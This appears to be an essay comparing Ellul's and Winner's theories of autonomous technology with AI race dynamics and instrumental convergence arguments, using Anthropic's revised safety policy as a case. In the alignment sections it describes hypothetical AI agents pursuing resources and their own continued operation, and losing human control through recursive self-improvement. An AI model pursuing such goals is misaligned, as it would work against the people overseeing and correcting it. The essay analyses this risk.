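# Ellul's autonomous technique compared with AI race and instrumental convergence arguments

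## Two traditions that describe technology out of control

Autonomous technology is the idea that modern technology has escaped human control and now follows its own course. Novelists, scientists and philosophers have expressed this idea since the early nineteenth century. It became a subject of social theory through *La Technique* (1954), by the French sociologist and lay theologian Jacques Ellul, and *Autonomous Technology* (1977), by the American political theorist Langdon Winner. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, have since given similar warnings. However, they base these warnings on the incentives of rival developers and the goals of the AI systems themselves.

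Both traditions can describe the same event. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic adopted a new safety policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the pledge to pause was gone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

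That explanation rests on rivalry. The company would have kept its promise if others had kept theirs, and it dropped the promise because they would not. A reader of Ellul would say that the promise was a moral limit placed on a technical process from outside, and that it failed as such limits do. On this view, the competitors explain little, because they too are only adopting the most effective method available. Both observers accept the same facts about the policy but disagree about what caused the company to abandon its promise.

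### Jacques Ellul

Ellul (1912–1994) grew up poor in Bordeaux, where his father was often out of work. Reading Marx in 1930 gave him an explanation of that poverty, according to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, and Marx remained the main influence on his sociology even after he rejected communism. He converted to Protestant Christianity soon afterwards. He trained as a historian of law, and in 1940 the Vichy government dismissed him from his university post for warning students not to return to German-held Alsace. He spent the rest of the war farming and helping Jewish families and resistance fighters reach safety. From the liberation until 1980 he taught the history and sociology of institutions at Bordeaux. Serving briefly on the city council convinced him that politicians are powerless against administration, and this belief shaped everything he wrote about using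 politics to steer technology.

Ellul thought that Marx's focus on capital was out of date, because capitalist and communist countries were pursuing much the same ends by much the same means. He considered the means more important, and called them *technique*. *Technique and Control* (Elwell, 2026), a study of Ellul's sociology, gives his definition of technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at" in all areas of life, and as efficient as their period allows. Besides machines, Elwell includes organisation (bureaucracies, supply chains, the division of labour) and the mental habit of looking for the most efficient route to a goal. A standardised school test and an advertising campaign are both technique. Ellul held that technique grows by building on itself, that people adopt the most efficient method without really choosing it, and that technique as a whole is not subject to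 outside judgement.

Hardly anyone in France noticed the book. John Wilkinson, who later translated it, could find only one review, in the London *Times*. It reached American readers through the novelist Aldous Huxley, who recommended it to the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a Californian institute looking for European work on technology. In March 1962 the editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* sponsored a week-long conference on technology in Santa Barbara. Ellul did not attend but sent a long essay summarising his case, which divided the participants. The Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of it but thought that Ellul had made technology into a Frankenstein's monster. Robert Watson-Watt, a pioneer of radar, attributed Ellul's gloom to an upbringing "mainly on a diet of printed paper".

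Knopf published Wilkinson's English translation, *The Technological Society*, in 1964, with an introduction by the sociologist Robert K. Merton. The title suggests a book about machines, but Ellul's concept of technique is broader. In the last chapter, Ellul (1964) writes of the technical world, "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided." Reviewers called him a prophet of disaster and complained that a concept covering everything explained nothing. He answered that he was describing what would probably happen if people failed to assert themselves, and he denied having shown that man is determined.

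The book still found an audience. The New Atlantis cites the philosopher Carl Mitcham's explanation that Christian sociologists used Ellul against racism and consumerism, and activists used him against American exceptionalism during the Vietnam War. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, also read the book, which his brother said "became Ted's Bible". Elwell gives the citation counts from Google Scholar, which rise from one in 1964 to 98 in 1989 and 352 in 2020, but cautions that some may be only passing mentions of technological determinism. Interest has recently revived in France too. Caraco (2026), in *Jacques Ellul*, reviews an anthology of more than 1,200 pages and a volume of conference papers, and finds Ellul useful for thinking about AI, though more as a call to individual lucidity than as a guide to collective action.

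### Langdon Winner

Winner came to the subject as a student at Berkeley. In December 1964 he heard a speaker on the steps of Sproul Hall urge the crowd to put their bodies upon the gears of an odious machine until it stopped. The machine was the university, and Winner later recognised his fondness for it as part of the problem. He wrote his book while at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the colleagues who commented on drafts included Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who had built the early chatbot ELIZA and become a critic of his own field. Winner later held a chair at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and in 2020 received the Bernal Prize, a career award in the social study of science (Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, *Langdon Winner Awarded 2020 John Desmond Bernal Prize*, 2020).

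Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, uses the title phrase as a general label for every view on which technology is somehow out of human control. He says that his usage stems most directly from Ellul, but he finds the idea "patently bizarre" on its surface and asks why so many level-headed people have believed it. He starts from the common-sense beliefs that people understand what they have made, that they control it, and that a tool is neutral between the purposes it might serve. He argues that modern experience casts doubt on all three. Most people understand only a minute part of the technology they depend on, weapons programmes and road networks expand as if by momentum, and technologies tend to favour some purposes and shut out others, so that the people in charge end up following the norms of the systems they nominally run. Schraube (2021), in *Winner’s Theory of Technological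 Politics*, describes the resulting programme as an inquiry into how technology changes people as well as what people do with it.

Much of Winner's book concerns *sociotechnical systems*, large arrangements of people, organisations and machines that depend on one another. An electricity supply, for example, consists of power stations and cables, but also engineers, regulators, price schedules and households that have thrown out their coal stoves. Such a system can be hard to change even when every component is simple and every employee is willing to change it.

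Critics have charged both writers with *technological determinism*. The term covers views on which technology follows a largely fixed course, shapes society, or both. These two claims are separable, since someone might think that inventions arrive in a more or less inevitable order but that societies remain free to ignore them. Winner's example of an ignored invention is the steam engine of Hero of Alexandria, which remained a toy in the ancient world. As Winner sets it out, the strong form of the doctrine holds that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition of all its other patterns, and that changes in technology are the most important single source of social change. He observes that few thinkers accept this outright. He does not accept it either, but he thinks it is a mistake to drop the whole subject after raising an objection about free will or the difficulty of isolating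 causes.

### The two warnings from AI alignment

Alignment researchers worry instead about AI systems capable enough that a mistake in their goals, or in who builds them and how fast, could be very hard to undo.

In AI race arguments, companies and states that compete to build powerful AI have a reason to cut back on safety, because whoever spends longer on testing may lose the lead to someone who spends less. This can happen even if no competitor is reckless or ill-informed. A related argument relies on selection instead of calculation. If the firms and systems with the fewest restraints spread fastest, restraint becomes rarer over time, whether or not anyone planned it.

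The other warning is about the AI systems and depends on the idea of an *agent*, something that chooses actions for the results it expects from them. A chess program is an agent in a limited sense, because it picks moves for the positions it expects to follow. An electricity supply is not an agent, although thousands of agents work to run it. Agents pursue *final goals* for their own sake and *intermediate goals* because they help achieve something else. Someone who wants to see Venice and someone who wants to open a bakery will both want money. The alignment argument is that machines with very different final goals would likewise share many intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. A capable machine that pursued those goals could come into conflict with the people around it.

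Both worries were in the news together in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe growing alarm inside the two companies. 央广网's *模型太强而不敢发布* (2026), published on the website of China's state radio, reports that staff fear executives might put profit before safety, which is a worry about incentives. The same report cites a warning from Meta's chief AI officer that people would struggle to keep control of AI through a wholly unconstrained process of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then helps to build the next. This second worry is about the machines themselves, and it would remain even if executives always put safety first.

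### Four meanings of "autonomous"

The word "autonomous" turns up on all sides of this discussion, and it carries at least four meanings.

The oldest meaning of *autonomous* is *self-governing*. Winner recalls that for Immanuel Kant, the will is autonomous when it follows moral laws it gives itself, and heteronomous when outside laws rule it. In the case of technology, the outside law that ought to govern is presumably human will, so calling technology autonomous means that human will does not govern it.

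Engineers usually use "autonomous" to mean *unsupervised*. A car is autonomous if it drives with nobody at the wheel, and an AI agent is autonomous if it works through a long task without a person approving each step. This kind of autonomy comes in degrees, and the owner ordinarily decides how much to allow. It isn't necessarily worrying, since even a thermostat runs unsupervised.

A historian who calls technology autonomous may mean that it is *causally independent of society*, so that wars, markets, laws and beliefs make no difference to what people invent or when. This is a very strong claim about both the past and the future.

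Finally, a process may be *beyond anyone's control*, meaning that no person, company or government can stop or redirect it. People can still cause every part of it. Drivers create a traffic jam by choosing to set out, for example, but none of them chose the jam or can end it.

Ellul mainly argues that technique is self-governing, a reality in itself with its own special laws. He also partly supports the claim that it is causally independent when he calls it the prime mover of social, political and economic change, although in his own history its nineteenth-century take-off depends on such things as population growth and the loosening of old taboos and groups. Winner needs to show only that technology is beyond anyone's control. He argues that people may remain formally in charge and still fail to govern it because they have adjusted their purposes to suit the means they have, which he calls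 reverse adaptation.

In the argument from races and selection, technology is also "beyond anyone's control". This is far from causal independence, because competition is entirely a social arrangement. In the argument from convergent subgoals, the intermediate goals that very different agents would share, "self-governing" is again the relevant sense, but it applies to a particular machine, which works out for itself what it needs to reach its final goal, whatever that is. Lack of supervision gives such a machine more room to act, but the argument does not depend on it. Its proponents ultimately fear a machine beyond anyone's control.

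### Where the arguments part

Three questions divide these four arguments.

If rivalry drives technical growth, a single developer, or several that all kept to a treaty, would advance more slowly and carefully. If technique drives its own growth, removing the rivalry would change little.

The two traditions differ on whether autonomy belongs to systems or to agents. Ellul and Winner describe sociotechnical systems as if they had requirements, although such systems don't want anything. Alignment writers can point to a machine that makes choices. Winner also quotes the economist Seymour Melman, who wrote about the Pentagon that "Men may be captives, but only of other men." The quotation reflects an older suspicion that talk of autonomous systems excuses powerful people from responsibility.

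Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company could slow AI development without regulation. Yet by late November 2026 Anthropic had postponed training a new model so that it could strengthen its safeguards, according to 央广网, and Meta's chief AI officer was criticising his own industry for assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only open question is whether it will be safe. Even Ellul's forecast was conditional. In the foreword that Elwell quotes, he wrote that if people go on adapting without thought, "the determinants will be transformed into inevitabilities".

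## Ellul's case that technique grows by itself

Ellul did not think technique had always grown by itself. In the second chapter of *The Technological Society*, he argues that until the eighteenth century people had few tools, improved them slowly, and relied on the worker's skill to make up for a tool's defects. Methods stayed local. Efficiency was only one reason for preferring a method, and habit or vanity could outweigh it. Swiss soldiers of the sixteenth century carried the great sword in at least nine forms, because each smith had his own way of making it. Even in the nineteenth century, manufacturers decorated sewing machines with cast-iron flowers. They soon gave this up as wasteful, which Ellul takes as a small sign of a general change, after which efficiency was the only consideration that counted.

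He then lists the features technique has had since that change. They are easier to understand as a chain in which each feature helps produce the next, ending with autonomy.

### Automatism

Ellul argues that people don't choose between methods, just as nobody chooses whether 4 is greater than 3. Once engineers have measured two methods and found one more efficient, the person who seems to choose between them only records the result, which a machine could do as well. He calls this *automatism*. His example is a surgical operation that used to be impossible. Once surgeons can perform it, he thinks, it is no longer something to choose or reject.

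Automatism also applies when a technical method competes with a non-technical one. Politics once depended on personal flair. In Ellul's account, Lenin turned it into a method that gave even mediocre politicians decent results, and his opponents then needed either a method of their own or enormously greater resources. People can still refuse to adopt the technical method, but Ellul expects them to lose.

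The comparison with numbers works only when methods can be ranked on a single scale. Two surgical procedures may differ in cost, pain, risk and years of life gained, and no measurement can determine how much pain a year of life is worth. Ellul comes close to this difficulty when he discusses firms that broke up their large plants after years of concentrating production. He says their managers had simply found the old arrangement less efficient from another point of view. That may be true, but somebody had to choose that point of view before measurement could show which arrangement was better.

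*The Technological System* (Ellul, 1980), the English translation of a book he published in 1977, gives a more careful account. (The translator uses "technology" for technique throughout.) Ellul now says that several options are usually open at the start and that politics may influence the first choice, but that results gradually eliminate the technically poor options. His example is nuclear reactor fuel. The United States chose enriched uranium, while France and Britain chose natural uranium because they wanted plutonium for bombs. After much testing and expense, he says, France and Britain had to admit that only enriched uranium was usable.

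This version is more believable because it allows for bad choices that last for years. But the example is weaker than Ellul supposed. Canada has built and exported power reactors that run on natural uranium, so at least two kinds of reactor were usable.

### Self-augmentation

Automatism could explain why people adopt a better method once they have one, but not why better methods keep appearing. Ellul explains that with *self-augmentation*, his claim that each technical advance leads to others with little decisive human intervention.

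Ellul argues that technique grows partly because so many people work to improve it. In a modern society almost everyone tries to improve the methods of their own trade, and factories put up suggestion boxes to collect workers' ideas. Small improvements accumulate until the next large step requires very little from the person who takes it. As evidence, Ellul cites how often people in different countries invent the same thing at the same time. He writes that by 1939 atomic research had reached nearly the same point in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France, and that the Americans got ahead because the others suffered invasion, defeat or a lack of materials. In the later book he advises readers not to take stories of technical espionage too seriously, since any advanced country can do by itself what another has done.

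Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable, but much weaker evidence that human decisions matter little. Physicists in several countries had read the same journals, and their governments had similar reasons to be interested.

Ellul also argues that one technique makes others possible. The internal-combustion engine made the car and the submarine possible. Operational research, a set of mathematical methods that military planners devised for certain decisions, proved useful for decisions of every kind. Techniques also create problems that only further techniques can solve. Ellul's example is the waste-disposal unit in the kitchen sink. It saved housework, but the waste polluted the rivers, and engineers then had to find a way to add oxygen to the water so that bacteria could break the waste down.

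Ellul sums up self-augmentation in two laws:

1. Within a given civilisation, technical progress is irreversible.
2. Technical progress tends to follow a geometric progression, not an arithmetic one.

The first law concerns techniques as a whole. People may abandon a particular technique, or get stuck on it for years, as aircraft designers did at the sound barrier, but the whole body of techniques shrinks only when a society collapses. Ellul compares technical progress to counting, because one can always add 1 to any number. This shows at most that nothing in technique itself would halt progress, since a person can still choose to stop counting. Ellul accepts that the physical world sets limits on growth, but he thinks people are far from reaching them, and that another century of progress would be quite enough to worry about.

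### Counting the combinations

Ellul bases the second law on combination. The more techniques people have, the more ways they can combine them. He describes propaganda as the product of combining techniques of communication, psychology, commerce and authoritarian government.

Ellul does no arithmetic here. An arithmetic progression adds the same amount at each step, and a geometric progression multiplies by the same factor. With $n$ techniques, there are $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs. Ten techniques give 45 pairs and twenty give 190, roughly four times as many. This growth is quadratic, which is faster than arithmetic growth but much slower than geometric growth.

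Propaganda, however, combines four techniques, so perhaps larger groups should count too. Each of $n$ techniques is either in a group or out of it, which makes $2^n$ possible groups. Leaving out the empty group and the $n$ groups with a single member gives $2^n - n - 1$. This comes to 1,013 for ten techniques and 1,048,555 for twenty. Each extra technique roughly doubles the total, which is exponential growth, or what Ellul calls geometric growth. His law therefore holds for possible combinations if groups of every size count, but not if only pairs do.

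But these figures show how combinations increase with the number of techniques, while the law is about how techniques increase over time. That depends on how many combinations people turn into new techniques. Suppose that one possible pair in a hundred yields a new technique each year. A society with 100 techniques has 4,950 pairs and gains about 50 techniques, increasing its total by half. A society with 1,000 techniques has 499,500 pairs and gains about 5,000, five times what it started with. This growth is faster than geometric and could not last long. Now suppose that a fixed number of researchers produce a fixed number of new techniques each year. Growth is then arithmetic, no matter how many combinations remain untried. For growth to be geometric, the number of productive researchers has to rise in step with the number of techniques.

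Ellul says that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for a century and a half, which would multiply it by 32,768. If he was right, this growth supports his second law better than his remarks about combination do. But the growth then comes from a larger workforce, which somebody had to train and pay. It must also slow eventually, because the number of technicians cannot grow faster than the population forever.

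Most possible combinations of techniques are useless, such as a spinning machine that also sorts punched cards. Someone has to search for the useful ones, pay for the work and adopt the result, so Ellul has to explain why people keep doing these things.

Ellul gives a reasonable account of how technicians search for better methods. Improving methods is part of their ordinary job, and in 1977 he adds that it takes no special talent, only training, equipment and persistence. Problems such as the polluted river also narrow the search by giving engineers something definite to solve. Yet he says almost nothing about how engineers work. Mitcham (2024), in *La Technique/Technology*, finds engineering conspicuously absent from all Ellul's books, although he regards it as the source of modern technology's dynamism.

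Ellul concedes that research must "pay off" in money, prestige or force, depending on the regime, and that without these motives nobody would fund it and there would be no technique. He also calls the state's action the deciding factor in atomic research. Elsewhere in the same chapter, though, he says that the preceding technical situation alone determines what comes next. These statements can both be true only if the second means something fairly modest, that existing techniques limit what people can invent next, while money and power influence which of these inventions they pursue, and how soon. Elwell thinks Ellul plays down the role of business and government, and points out that the Allied armed forces prompted the development of the early computer because they needed accurate calculations for artillery.

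Ellul explains adoption by automatism and the general enthusiasm for technical progress. He describes the outcry that follows when a union leader calls productivity a "social scourge" during a recession. If he is right, people adopt new methods partly because they believe in progress. The later book treats this belief as a product of technical growth, so that each reinforces the other. This could well be true, but it means that technical growth depends partly on people's opinions.

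### From unity to autonomy

Ellul also argues that techniques form a unity (his translator prefers "monism"), so people cannot keep the good ones and discard the rest. All techniques share the same basic features, and each already includes the proper way of using it. He says a driver who runs over a neighbour has committed a crime, not found another use for the car. He therefore rejects the common view that technique is harmless and only its misuse does damage.

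Ellul applies this to the police. Files that help detectives catch criminals work best if they cover everyone. A police force that tries to be efficient will therefore end up watching the whole population, even if the government has no sinister plan. In 1951 the Paris prefect of police described files recording whether officers had ever suspected a person for any reason.

Ellul's most famous example is the atomic bomb. He argues that research had to produce the bomb first because it was the simplest use of atomic energy, and building a power station meant solving all the bomb's problems and several more. He quotes the French politician Jacques Soustelle, who said of the bomb, "Since it was possible, it was necessary."

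Ellul was wrong about the physics. Physicists in Chicago achieved a controlled chain reaction in December 1942, before anyone had built a bomb, and Canada and Japan have generated nuclear power for decades without ever building one. His point about money is better. Governments were paying for atomic research because of the war, and he thinks the peaceful research would have stopped if they had stopped paying. However, this would make the two kinds of research inseparable because governments funded both.

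Ellul's claim that techniques form a unity becomes more convincing when he explains how they came to be linked. He begins with English textiles, where each solution to a production problem created another problem elsewhere. The flying shuttle of 1733 allowed weavers to work faster, which created a shortage of yarn. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and Edmund Cartwright developed the power loom in response.

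In Ellul's account, owners grouped their looms around a single source of power, and large factories needed careful organisation. The factories also needed capital and distant customers, so banks, corporations and railways grew up to serve them. Workers crowded into cities, where life was hard to bear without planning and mass entertainment. Eventually the state had to coordinate all of this, and it used propaganda to win people's consent.

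Ellul regards every step in this sequence as necessary. The early steps are persuasive, because a yarn shortage is a definite problem and whoever solves it can make money. The later steps are less persuasive, because miserable city-dwellers may have needed some amusement, but it did not have to be the cinema.

The same sort of dependence spreads techniques across borders. Ellul calls this spread *universalism*. When shipping companies adopted tankers of more than 30,000 tons, French ports could not take them directly. Unloading the oil into small boats added about three dollars a ton, so the French built a new harbour at Lavéra to the international specification without anyone ordering them to. War and trade spread techniques too, and colonised peoples took up their conquerors' machines partly to get rid of the conquerors. Universalism also means that technique enters every activity, including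 art, rest and family life.

Modern technique needed loosened groups and customs to take off in England and France. Ellul also argues that wherever it arrives now, it breaks up communities and customs itself, and so creates the conditions it once depended on. If he is right, its later growth depends much less on luck than its beginning did.

Ellul concludes that technique is autonomous because people adopt the most efficient method without choosing it, each method leads to others, nobody can separate out the harmful ones, and no country can opt out. Economic, political or moral objections from outside therefore cannot change its course. He does not claim that technique is independent of the laws of nature. Early attempts to mechanise bread-making failed, for instance, because living dough could not be kept to a machine's timetable, and the machines succeeded only after people's taste in bread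 had changed. Ellul expects people to change in this way whenever they do not fit what technique requires.

Ellul's argument is partly circular. He says the growth of technique produces autonomy, but he also calls autonomy the essential condition for technical development. His example is a police force, which must be free of legal scruples before it can become fully efficient. Growth and autonomy can reinforce each other, but Ellul still needs another explanation of how the process began, and he finds one in the social history of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

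### Technique as a system without feedback

Mitcham recounts that Ellul borrowed the concept of a system in response to objections to his definition and a quarter of a century of technical change. The sociologists Talcott Parsons and Niklas Luhmann had used the concept to describe society, and Ellul thought it suited technique even better. In a system, a change in one element affects all the others. This improves on his earlier argument for unity, which relied heavily on resemblance, because things can resemble one another without being connected. Lovasz (2023), in *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology*, uses Luhmann's work to defend a similar view, that technology is a self-referential system, autonomous from human beings and from other social systems.

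Ellul argues that technique grows without aiming at any end. The Frailest Thing's *Jacques Ellul on Adaptation of Human Beings to the Technical Milieu* (2017) lists the traits he gave in a 1963 essay, including growth that is "causal but not directed to ends". Each development follows from earlier ones. Engineers have local aims, such as a cheaper valve or a faster printer, but nobody aims at the result as a whole. Ellul repeats the point in the later book: "The system has no intention and no objective." This statement counts against the criticism that he treats technique as a person.

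The later book's most important addition is the *absence of feedback*. Ellul uses "feedback" to mean a mechanism that detects a mistake and corrects it at its source, as a thermostat does when it turns down the heating in a hot room. Opening a window also cools the room, but the heating stays on. Ellul thinks that technical societies mostly relieve the effects of their mistakes and leave the causes in place. When technical change leaves old or less capable people unable to cope, the authorities set up a social service for them but do not alter the change that excluded them.

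His main example is mass housing. Planners could see that estates built to the cheapest technical standard were a social disaster, but builders kept putting them up for twenty years, because nobody could start over with so many decisions made and so much equipment in place. He says much the same of the supersonic airliner Concorde and of a waste incinerator at Pau, in south-western France. Once people launch such a project, they finish it, even after they realise how badly it will turn out.

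The system responds to information about its own working but lacks information about its effects on everything else. Elwell's example of the algorithms that select social media posts fits this distinction well. They constantly adjust to data about clicks and time spent, and often favour extreme content as a result, but nobody has given them the goal of better information or closer friendships. Ellul thought that computers might record many outside effects, but a person would still have to carry the results back to the point where the process starts. That person would then be judging technique from outside, which its autonomy is supposed to rule out. The distinction between the two kinds of information may explain why Mitcham can write that the system has "feedback structures" when Ellul gives a whole section to their absence.

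Outside correction does sometimes happen. Ellul quotes a writer who says that anyone who starts using the insecticide DDT against malaria must go on using it year after year. But in 1972, five years before the book came out, a US government agency belatedly banned most uses of DDT because of the harm it was doing. Ellul is right if he means that technical development has no built-in means of correcting its side effects, but not if he means that nobody can ever correct them.

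### Could anything count against him?

Ellul's early reviewers complained that a concept covering everything explained nothing. A harsher version of the complaint is that he has made his theory impossible to refute. When a government interferes with some technical development, Ellul says that it will achieve nothing or do harm if it acts from sentiment or theory, and that it must be using political technique if it acts effectively. When farmers give up a method that has ruined their soil, he says that they do so only because of some new technical advance. Every outcome seems to fit the theory. This is more awkward given the later book, where Ellul praises an analysis on which a statement counts as scientific knowledge only if some possible evidence could show it to be false.

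The best reply is that a broad definition makes no prediction, so it cannot be true or false, but it can still be a useful way of grouping facts. Ellul says something similar about his method. His system starts as a model, judged first by whether it helps people understand the facts. He adds that the model must then be tested against reality, and he insists that no technique, however autonomous, can develop without the necessary economic and political conditions.

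Several of the claims he makes with the concept could be shown to be false. The first law would be false if a society gave up a large part of its techniques without collapsing. He also predicted that France would come to resemble the United States within thirty years, and that China would in perhaps eighty. He contradicts one claim himself. In 1977 he writes that "at no time does man forgo using a technological apparatus," but shortly afterwards he admits that the United States had given up its supersonic airliner. He calls such cases very rare, but he does not count the abandoned techniques as well as the successful ones, which would be necessary to check this.

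So the reply works, but only for a weaker theory than the one Ellul usually states. He moves towards this weaker theory in the later book when he says that everything happens "as if" technique had its own force of progression. *In and Out of Control* goes further. It separates Ellul's account of what technique essentially is, which depends on efficiency, from his account of the conditions under which technique becomes autonomous. It rejects the first and rebuilds the second around the fact that people can copy a technique from one setting to another. For example, an admiral and a supermarket can use the same mathematics from operational research. On this revised theory, technical processes may still augment themselves and escape control much as Ellul says, but there is no reason to think that they impose one particular set of values on their users.

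## Winner's case that systems adapt purposes to means

Winner shares the complaint that no evidence could count against Ellul's argument. He describes *The Technological Society* as a book that readers "refute in dozens of ways, and then lose sleep over". He wants to explain why the book still troubles them, using claims that evidence could in principle support or undermine.

Some of Winner's criticisms concern the details of self-augmentation. Ellul treats science and technique as one activity, although science is a way of knowing and technology a way of doing. He describes inventions as accumulating in an orderly way, whereas historians of science had begun to find periods of conflict and sudden changes of direction. He also fails to distinguish a laboratory discovery from its use in the wider world.

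A more serious objection applies to every theory that treats technology as an evolving species. Such theories conclude that people hardly matter, but their categories left out people's choices from the start. Winner therefore restates Ellul's claim as a conditional. Technique will grow quickly if people are willing to seek and adopt new methods, if every technical field has organisations developing such methods, and if there are existing techniques to combine. Whether a particular society meets these conditions is a question of fact.

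### Drift and the technological imperative

Winner uses the term *technological drift* for change that nobody steers. People develop many technologies, each for a narrow purpose, and the effects interact in ways that none of them expected. This is awkward for the usual theory of American democracy, in which people who share an interest organise to defend it. People harmed by a new technology often discover their interest only after the harm is done, when they can ask for little more than compensation. Winner calls this the politics of "barndoor closure". For example, American children had been watching television for almost thirty years before social scientists began to study its effects on them.

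Ignorance explains only part of this. City planners could easily have predicted that streets would get louder, and could have limited the noise before it endangered health. Winner explains that "unintended consequences are not *not* intended", meaning that the original plans rarely included any attempt to prevent them. People expect a new technology to do more than its makers had in mind, and they put up with some harm for the sake of the pleasant surprises. Winner thinks this attitude is so widespread that any proposal to restrain innovation until somebody understands its effects sounds like an attack on progress.

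The *technological imperative* is a more definite idea. Winner writes that "technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments". A car is of little use without roads, fuel and repair shops. A technique can also create scarcity, as when donor hearts became scarce after surgeons learned to transplant them. Winner says there is nothing mysterious about this, and compares it to having a child, which also commits people to a long series of further actions. But a society may not know at the start what those commitments will be. Once households rely on electricity, somebody has to build enough power stations to supply them, and anyone who objects to the next station seems to oppose providing light and heat.

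An imperative of this kind depends on an earlier choice. People must meet it if they want electricity from a large network, but it does not follow that they had to want electricity, or that a large network was the only way to get it. Over time, though, the earlier choice becomes very hard to undo because so many other things come to depend on it.

### From size to the control of ends

Winner borrows the medical term *apraxia*, an inability to perform coordinated movements, to describe what happens when a large technical network loses an important part and the whole network stops or falls into chaos. One of his examples is the blackout of November 1965, when a relay tripped at a power station in Ontario and about 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States lost electricity. The other is the energy crisis that followed the Middle East war of 1973 and began with a deliberate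 decision to withhold oil.

The book's main argument is driven by fear of apraxia and begins with size. Technical systems grow because some tasks need a great many parts working together and because large operations are often cheaper per unit than small ones. Their parts come to depend on one another, and each system also depends on others, as a steelworks depends on railways and power stations. Its managers therefore face uncertainty about things that other people control. They can reduce that uncertainty by planning and by bringing suppliers and customers under the same management wherever possible.

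The last step of the argument is Winner's original contribution. A large system also depends on whoever decides what it is for, such as customers or a legislature, and these people can change their minds. Managers see this as one more source of uncertainty, which they have the same reason to control as the others.

An electricity company shows how this might work. It needs coal, so it buys a mine. It also needs years to plan and build a power station, so its managers have to know how much electricity people will want when the station opens. They can rely on a forecast or persuade households to buy electric heaters. If they persuade enough households, the station will meet a real demand, but one that exists partly because the company was going to build the station.

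Winner calls this *reverse adaptation*, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". It also happens to individuals. A general wish to get about becomes a wish for a car. Speed-reading courses turn reading, which can have many purposes, into a way of taking in the most information per minute. An official of the organisation that ran the college entrance tests said American schools neglected writing because a computer marked the tests and could not mark an essay. Mars Hill Audio pairs this idea with Robert Merton's remark that in a technical society know-how "takes on an ultimate value".

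The step from controlling supplies to controlling purposes is weaker than the earlier ones. Managers may want to fix the demand for their product but lack the power to do it. They can also deal with uncertainty in other ways, such as keeping reserves or designing a network so that losing one part does less damage. Winner shows that people who run large systems have a motive for reverse adaptation, but we can learn how often they act on it and succeed only by studying cases.

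### Five patterns of reverse adaptation

Winner describes five patterns in how systems adapt purposes to means, some of which resemble the intermediate goals that alignment writers expect capable machines to share. He often writes that "the system" seeks or decides something, but he explains that human beings are "fully present, acting, and thinking" inside it.

The first is control of markets. In classical economics, customers decide through the market what firms produce and at what price. Winner follows the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who argued that large firms can escape this control by buying their suppliers, using their size to set prices for smaller firms, or signing long contracts that fix prices and quantities in advance. Galbraith's examples include General Motors and U.S. Steel.

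In the second pattern, systems control the agencies that are supposed to regulate them where markets fail. Railways, oil companies and public utilities have long dominated the agencies that oversee them. Winner thinks the best examples are public bodies, such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways and could more or less write its own instructions. *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff* (Hanks and Hanks, 2015) applies reverse adaptation to nuclear power. Insurance against a major accident would have been too expensive for the companies that were to run the reactors, so in 1957 the US Congress changed the law to suit the reactors by passing the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the companies' liability.

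In the third pattern, an organisation achieves its purpose and its staff then look for a new mission that matches what they can already do. If the organisation were simply a tool, people would put it away or give it another job. After landing astronauts on the Moon, NASA proposed a space shuttle, flights to Mars, asteroid colonies and a new type of short take-off aircraft. Winner thinks every proposal rested on the same argument, that the country should not break up such a capable team. He sums it up as "Give the system something to do. Anything." He finds the same reasoning in military aviation, where the nation may not need a new bomber, but the manufacturers need the contract and whole cities depend on the manufacturers.

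The fourth pattern is the shaping of needs. Companies use advertising and product design to encourage people to want what the companies are equipped to make. Winner argues that these wants do not arise independently, so they cannot serve as an outside check on the companies. He does not say that the wants are false. Someone who badly wants an automatic garage door opener really does want one. He accepts that people's needs have always depended on their society, but he thinks no earlier society stimulated them so deliberately or on such a scale.

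Finally, an organisation whose growth has slowed may find or create a crisis. The crisis may be a threat, as when the Department of Defense discovers a "gap" between American and foreign weapons just as Congress loses interest in new ones. This works best when military planners on two continents can each point to what the others are doing. The crisis may also be a shortage, even a real one, but the organisation usually has most of the information about it. Outsiders can see that something is running out, but they can't judge why or what else might be done. In the 1970s American power companies spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis. Winner calls such combinations "double reverse adaptations".

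### The disagreement with Ellul about the state

Ellul believed that all these separate systems would end up under one authority. He argued that each technique must be coordinated with the others, and that only the state can coordinate them all. He expected an elite of planners and technicians to run the state, while voters and politicians became irrelevant.

Winner accepts much of this, including that in many industries a few large organisations replace many small ones, and that most large organisations still give orders from the centre. However, he thinks reverse adaptation makes the last step unlikely. By the time the state could try to combine the railways, the power companies and the aircraft industry into a single plan, each would be large enough to resist, and those in charge would have good reason to. They ask the government for money and favourable rules, but don't give it control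 of their affairs in return. Influence therefore runs "from megatechnical systems to the state". In an example from Hanks and Hanks, once most families live in houses far from shops and workplaces, a government can no longer sensibly build subways for them, even if it would prefer to.

This also changes the meaning of *technocracy*, which usually means rule by technical experts. In Winner's version, experts are not essential, because any intelligent person in power with accurate information about existing systems would make roughly the same decisions. For example, a senator can see how many jobs depend on the next aircraft contract without understanding aircraft.

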